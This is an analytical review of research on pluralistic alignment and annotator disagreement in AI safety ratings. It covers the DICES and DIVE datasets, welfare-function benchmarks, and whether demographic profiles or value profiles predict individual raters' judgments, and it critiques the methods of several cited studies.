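Training chatbots raises a similar problem to aggregating labels. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people prefer on average. In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed three ways a model could be pluralistic instead.

An "Overton pluralistic" model presents every reasonable answer to a question. If asked whether jokes about old age are acceptable, it would set out the main positions instead of choosing one. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult. A "steerably pluralistic" model can answer faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a culture or an ethical theory, though broad categories may lead it to stereotype. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that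 population finds such jokes acceptable, the model will call them acceptable 60% of the time. It will also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity unless its developers restrict the range of answers.

The paper also proposed three types of benchmark, one of which is close to the question of majority votes. A jury-pluralistic benchmark measures how much each member of a chosen group of people, the jury, values a model's answer. It then combines their scores by an explicit rule, called a welfare function. One family of rules in the paper is

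w = ((1/n) Σ u_i^(1−a))^(1/(1−a))

where u_i is juror i's score, n is the number of jurors and a sets how much inequality counts against an answer. When a is 0, the result is the average. When a is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as a grows without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Suppose three jurors must compare two answers:

| | Jurors' scores | Average (a = 0) | Geometric mean (a = 1) | Lowest score |
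|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Answer B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The average selects answer A, which one juror strongly dislikes, while the other two rules select answer B. The benchmark doesn't establish which rule is right, but it requires developers to state which one they use. It also assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which the paper lists as a limitation.

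This design resembles the multi-annotator model, but the Roadmap takes the idea from *Jury Learning*, a 2022 paper by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues. Gordon also co-wrote the Roadmap. The Roadmap's main text cites neither the 2021 paper on annotator-level labels nor the paper on the multi-annotator model.

The Google group's paper that the Roadmap draws on is DICES, listed in its references as "Aroyo et al., 2023". Sorensen and colleagues cite it three times, to support treating human variation as signal instead of noise, to say that safety judgments vary globally, and to suggest grouping jurors by a characteristic such as nationality when there is too little data on each person. The first use matches the paper's argument, but the other two go further than its evidence, since DICES covers only two countries and its analysis concentrates on the US set.

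The Roadmap's own experiments compared language models with survey answers, rather than with DICES, before and after alignment training. The training usually moved the models further from the human distribution. For Google's Gemma 7B and US survey respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 would be a perfect match.

### From disagreement about labels to disagreement about preferences

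The case for individual labels applies more directly to preference data, in which people say which of two chatbot answers they prefer. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement in this data as a *Selbstzweck* (German for an end in itself), not only when it improves a model's scores.

Their argument rests partly on research by Michael Zhang and colleagues, who found that annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error. In one MultiPref example, some annotators preferred a chatbot to say that a language model doesn't need a body to be sentient, while others preferred it to say that the question is open. If developers keep only the majority's choice, training rewards the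 model for a decisive answer here as much as it does when all annotators agree.

Xu and colleagues draw on the Google group's work in two recommendations. They recommend careful recruitment, citing DICES as an example, and they ask developers to release annotator-level preferences, "echoing" the 2021 paper on annotator-level labels. HelpSteer2 shows that releasing these preferences is practical, because its developers first published only average scores and later added the individual ones.

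The paper is a four-page position statement with no new experiments. It concedes that collecting varied preferences costs more and that nobody can yet reliably separate error from legitimate disagreement. For decisions that need a single outcome, it points to courts, which preserve the minority's reasons by publishing dissenting opinions, although their rulings still bind the minority.

### Studies that use the DICES ratings

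Several groups outside Google have used DICES. *SimBench* (2025) tests how well language models simulate human answers and includes the larger DICES set, with an average of 72 responses per question. This requires many ratings per question, because three or five would only roughly show the distribution a model should match. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) extends the approach to AI-generated images with its own dataset.

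In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) criticise DICES for its narrow pool of annotators, but the benchmark they build from its prompts doesn't preserve what DICES measured. They report 43,050 samples after adding synthetic prompts and removing near-duplicates. But DICES has only 1,340 conversations, and 43,050 is exactly the number of rows in DICES-350 before quality filtering, one for each pairing of 350 conversations and 123 annotators. They also attach the annotators' demographic details to the prompts they rated, as if the details described the prompts. They then have language models judge safety and count low sensitivity to demographics as a good result. Since they don't compare those judgments with the human ratings, the benchmark can't show whether the models reflect how people differ.

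*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that the DICES paper left open, which is how to tell why annotators disagree. It distinguishes misunderstanding of the task, which calls for better training, from unclear instructions, which call for clearer wording, and differing values, which call for deliberation. The method marks which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text. It then fits a simple model to each annotator's ratings to show which concepts lead that person to answer "unsafe".

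The models predicted language models' safety labels with more than 80% accuracy. When applied to DICES, they suggested that annotators had misread instructions and that demographic groups had different priorities. This analysis is possible because DICES has a full set of ratings from each annotator, although 350 conversations are few for 483 concepts. The method can show that an annotator consistently reacts to a concept, but not whether the cause is a value or a consistent misreading. Oesterling and colleagues note that unclear policy and differing values are often hard to separate.

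*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether DICES can help models represent different people. The researchers prompted and trained language models to predict judgments in DICES, D3CODE (a later release of D3) and POPQUORN. Some models received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographic profile, and in one version they had to reason about how that profile might change the annotator's reaction.

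| Average over datasets and models | Text only | With profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for individuals, prompted | 0.587 | 0.588 |
| Accuracy for individuals, trained | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| Squared error for the whole pool, prompted | 0.191 | 0.128 |
| Squared error for the whole pool, trained | 0.120 | 0.075 |

The accuracy figures give equal weight to offensive and inoffensive items. Profiles barely improved predictions of individual judgments, but they considerably improved predictions of the share of the whole pool that would object. Wang and colleagues explain this by separating each judgment into a predictable part and a personal remainder with variance σ². The full σ² counts as error when predicting one person, but it shrinks to σ²/n in an average over n people, so a small demographic effect becomes easier to see. In DICES, no single demographic attribute accounted for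 more than 1.7% of the variation among people rating the same conversation, though combinations such as race and gender could account for more.

Part of the gain in the pooled result may come simply from profiles making a model's answers vary. If 30% of annotators find a text offensive, a model that answers "no" for everyone is right about 70% of them but has a squared error of 0.09 for the pool. A model that answers "yes" for a random 30% would have almost no error for the pool, yet would be right about only 58% of individuals. Variation alone wouldn't explain why models with profiles also gave better direct estimates of how most people would react. Giving the models shuffled profiles, as GRASP does with its annotators, would show how much of the improvement depends on who the annotators are.

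## Whether demographic groups can stand in for a person's perspective

Recruiting annotators by age, gender and ethnicity helps capture different perspectives only if those categories relate to how people judge. The Google group argues that people in the same category tend to share social experiences that shape their judgements but are hard to measure. *Whose View of Safety?* describes demographics as "a stand-in for lived experiences". A category used this way is called a demographic proxy.

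### Thirty groups and a thousand images

Charvi Rastogi led that 2025 paper, with Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Aroyo among her 12 co-authors. It makes the strongest recent case for using demographic groups as a proxy for perspective, based on the DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) dataset. DIVE contains 1,000 prompts, each with an image that an AI model generated from it. The pairs came from a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, and the researchers favoured pairs on which trained safety annotators had disagreed.

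They recruited 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. The 637 annotators who remained after quality checks had each rated about 50 pairs from 0 to 4, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

| Groups compared | Average harm to self | Probability that the first group's score is higher: harm to self | The same: harm to others |
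|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White annotators | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z and Gen X or older | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A probability of 0.5 would mean no difference, presumably with ties counted as half. The differences by gender and ethnicity are real but modest, and they shrink when people judge harm to others. The paper also reports a significant effect of age (p < 0.01), which is hard to believe. With about 10,000 ratings per generation, the standard error of the 0.503 figure would be roughly 0.004 even if every rating were independent, which is larger than the figure's difference from 0.5.

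Some combinations of attributes identified more cohesive groups. On the group association index (GAI), which compares agreement within a group to its agreement with everyone else, Gen Z scored 1.04 and Black annotators 1.12, but Gen Z Black annotators scored 1.39. Among the groups defined by two attributes, only the scores for Gen Z Black annotators and Black millennials (1.30) remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Black annotators in the oldest age group scored 1.06.

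Gen Z Black annotators had a GAI of 1.39 but still disagreed with each other a lot. Their agreement was 0.33 within the group and 0.24 with everyone else, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The group had about 42 members, each of whom rated 50 of the 1,000 pairs, so the 0.33 is based on only about two ratings per pair.

The ethnic categories were also broad. The researchers filled the "East Asian" groups from both the East Asian and the Middle Eastern categories of Prolific, an online recruitment platform. That group's GAI of 0.98 may be better evidence about this mixture than about whether East Asian people share a perspective.

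The researchers also asked a small language model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, to rate the images. Without demographic information, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.024 with those of the human groups. When they told it to take a particular group's perspective, the correlation rose to 0.23, which is still low.

Demographics may not explain this increase. In the published prompts, the researchers explained that 0 means safe and 4 means very unsafe only when they also specified a demographic group. In the baseline prompt, they requested a score from 0 to 4 without explaining which end was harmful. The correlation also rose by a similar amount for every gender, generation and ethnicity, as it would if explaining the scale had caused the increase. A fair test would explain the scale in both prompts.

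### From a group average to one person

The main objection to demographic proxies is the risk of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's view or behaviour from a group average. Suppose 70% of older annotators and 60% of younger ones find a joke about old age offensive. The best guess for anyone in either group is "offensive", so knowing a person's age would not make the guess more accurate.

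In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict individual labels. They started from Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' multi-task model, which has a separate classifier for each annotator. They added a layer for each demographic group between the text encoder and these classifiers, so that all women, for example, shared one layer. They also trained a control model in which they assigned annotators to groups at random.

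They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators in the US. The table shows F1 on individual labels for some of the groups.

| Annotators | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Non-binary | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences between models was statistically significant. For most groups, the random assignment had the highest average score.

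The design made a gain difficult to achieve. If a linear group layer G feeds directly into annotator j's linear classifier, as the description suggests, then the score for text e is

w_j · (G e) + b_j = (Gᵀ w_j) · e + b_j

The right-hand side is a linear classifier for annotator j, which the original model could already have learned. The group layer could therefore help only by letting each annotator's classifier learn from the labels of others in their group. The experiment tests whether demographics add anything to a person's own labels, not whether they are useful on their own.

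Orlikowski and colleagues give further reasons for caution. They tested attributes one at a time, although being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education. They also used a broad collection of toxic comments, and expect demographics to matter more when comments target the groups being modelled. Earlier research found, for instance, that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other annotators do.

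### When a profile works like a name

The follow-up study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), dealt with the first of these limits by combining age, gender, race and education. It used 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and chatbot safety. The safety ratings came from the smaller DICES set. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model, on four kinds of input: the text alone, the text with the annotator's demographics, the text with an ID number for the annotator, and the text with both. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds.

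When a model had to predict how annotators it had seen in training would label new texts, demographics improved its predictions on all five tasks, but annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. When the model had to predict the labels of people it had not seen in training, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone.

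Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the two results differed because the model was using detailed profiles to recognise individuals. If only one annotator is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile identifies her as reliably as an ID number. If the model had instead learned how women or older people tend to label, that knowledge should have carried over to new people. Their check supported this explanation, since the largest gains came from annotators whose profile nobody else shared, while those with common profiles showed no consistent gain.

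However, Eve Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotator IDs made them worse than using the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that differences in the datasets or model designs may explain it.

In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argued that the 2023 null result came from training thousands of separate classifiers on about 20 labels each. They combined attributes including education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality into one list of numbers per annotator. During training, their model moved two annotators' lists closer together when the annotators gave a text the same label, and further apart when they disagreed. Its F1 on individual labels was 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, compared with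 0.608 and 0.543 for a multi-task model like Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues'.

That comparison flatters the new model. About 43% of the hate-speech test labels and 45% of the toxicity ones are positive, so a program that always answered "hateful" or "toxic" would score about 0.60 and 0.62. The results also depend heavily on which text encoder the researchers used:

| Text encoder | Hate speech: text only | Hate speech: with demographics | Toxicity: text only | Toxicity: with demographics |
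|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Adding demographic information to BERT or RoBERTa raised the hate-speech score by about 0.01, well within the variation between runs. The gain for toxicity, 0.03 to 0.04, is more convincing.

Even this gain could come from recognising individual annotators. Zhang and Çöltekin kept the texts in the training and test sets separate, but not the annotators. Going by their published counts, nearly all the hate-speech test annotators and about two-thirds of the toxicity ones also appeared in training. With six or more attributes, many profiles may have been unique to one annotator. They did not try replacing the profile with an ID number or test separately on new annotators, so the study does not overturn the 2025 result.

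*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case for using demographics. Its model directs each prediction to specialised sub-networks based on the text and the annotator's profile. On a large toxicity dataset, the model had the lowest error for every demographic group. Only 40% of the test annotators had appeared in training, so this result is less likely to come from recognising individuals. But the model also learned an embedding for each annotator, and the comparison models differed in more than their use of demographics. On the DICES safety ratings, where demographics had little influence, a fine-tuned Llama model did better.

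### Values, attitudes and past ratings

If demographics stand in for experiences and values, researchers could try to describe the values directly. The DIVE paper recommends testing "value profiles", a method that Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) developed in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*. Three of that paper's co-authors, Pushkar Mishra, Roma Patel and Verena Rieser, also worked on DIVE, and Taylor Sorensen also led the *Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*.

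A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a short description of the values they suggest, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model uses this description to predict the person's ratings of other items. The researchers compared this second model with versions that received demographics, the past ratings themselves, or nothing about the person. They tested on people whose ratings they had not used to train the second model.

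They measured how much each kind of information reduced the prediction error:

information = average of −ln p without it − average of −ln p with it

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual answer. If knowing someone's values raises p from 0.5 to 0.6, the error falls by 0.18, from 0.69 to 0.51.

A person's past ratings were more informative than their value profile or demographics. On the four larger datasets, value profiles written by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Demographics generally gave a small, statistically insignificant gain. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of US political opinions, where demographics beat value profiles because they included political affiliation, which is much closer to a direct statement of someone's views than age or gender is.

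Aroyo, Prabhakaran and their colleagues designed DICES to study demographic differences. Sorensen and colleagues sorted its annotators into two clusters with different value profiles, which preserved 60% of the information in past ratings and predicted answers better than country did. When they used four clusters, each cut across the demographic groups almost evenly.

However, the two clusters differed mainly in overall sensitivity to toxic language. Calling someone "sensitive to potential harm" may only restate that they often answered "unsafe", without revealing a value behind the answers. The comparison also favours value profiles because they draw on a person's earlier answers to the same kind of question, whereas demographics are available before someone has rated anything. Using value profiles and demographics together generally gave the best predictions.

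Another approach is to ask annotators about attitudes relevant to the task. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) argues that demographic differences "only partly explain disagreement". It cites Fleisig's 2023 study of hate speech, in which race was an important predictor but gender and education were not. People's use of social media, and whether they considered toxic content a problem, also greatly improved prediction. Some disagreement has a more specific cause, as when Venezuelan annotators made apparent errors in labelling images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations.

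### Why group differences predict individuals poorly

These results are less contradictory than they look. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DIVE and seven other datasets with a model that can be written as

rating = overall average + annotator's strictness + item's severity + remainder

They then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to see how much of the variation in strictness these attributes explained. The model accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, which makes it a useful check on the DIVE results. Adding demographics improved the fit significantly in six of the eight datasets, including DIVE (p < 0.001), but reduced the variance between annotators by only 8.9% in DIVE, 7.4% in the larger DICES set and 5.25% on average.

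An 8.9% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between a person's demographics and their strictness. That is enough to produce clear differences between the averages of large groups, but it leaves more than 90% of the variance between individuals unexplained. Once a model has enough of someone's past labels, it can estimate their strictness directly, and demographics add little to the estimate.

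The 8.9% could understate what demographics explain, because the model assumes each group is equally strict or lenient about all content. If older annotators objected more to jokes about old age but less to swearing, the two differences could cancel out. Orlikowski and colleagues' point about broad toxicity data raises the same possibility. Xu and Jurgens also conclude that the effect of identity depends on the task and is less consistent for socially neutral tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar.

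### Representation, prediction and steering

Demographic categories work best for checking who is represented in a pool of annotators. The DIVE team simulated projects with five ratings per image and counted the images that one group would probably flag as unsafe while everyone else passed them. Among the 450 prompt-image pairs chosen for possible bias, they found 24 to 28 such cases each for Black, Latinx and South Asian annotators. A project that left out one of these groups could miss those images, even though ethnicity is a poor predictor of any one person's rating.

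Safety judgments also vary with geography. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups by their answers to a global values survey. They estimated that, in most of the datasets they tested, roughly 10% of items would be considered unsafe by only one of the four groups. For example, all five annotators from one group found a comment about the Roman Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from another group did. Some of these items probably reflect chance, since a group needed only three ratings to count, and a stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3%.

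Fleisig and colleagues also argue for checking representation even if demographics don't predict people's views, because people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. A balanced pool may still lack a range of relevant attitudes, so they advise projects to ask about whatever is likely to cause disagreement on the task.

Demographics are a poor substitute for a person's own labels when predicting that person's judgement. The strongest case for using them is as a first guess about someone who has not labelled anything, but even then they gave almost no benefit in the 2025 experiments. A service designed to adapt to a user would do better to ask for a few ratings. Political questions are a partial exception if the profile includes party or ideology.

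Using demographics to steer a model falls between these two cases. Demographics can help a model estimate how a population would divide. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, giving models the annotators' profiles improved predictions of the share of the whole pool that would object to a text. But a model asked to speak for "a Gen Z Black woman" may present a modest average tendency as the view of everyone in the group. The evidence that models can represent groups accurately is also weak. On D3, the offensiveness dataset with annotators from 21 countries, none of the four models that Saakyan and colleagues tested consistently beat a program that always answered "unsafe". All four were fairly small, so the result may not apply to the strongest current models.

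Value profiles are a more transparent way to steer a model because a person can read and correct them. In a test by Sorensen and colleagues, Gemini correctly identified which of two profiles had been used to generate a set of predictions in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the predictions changed in ways that fit the profiles. But the profiles are still guesses about why people answered as they did, and the researchers leave to future work the question of whether people feel well represented by them.
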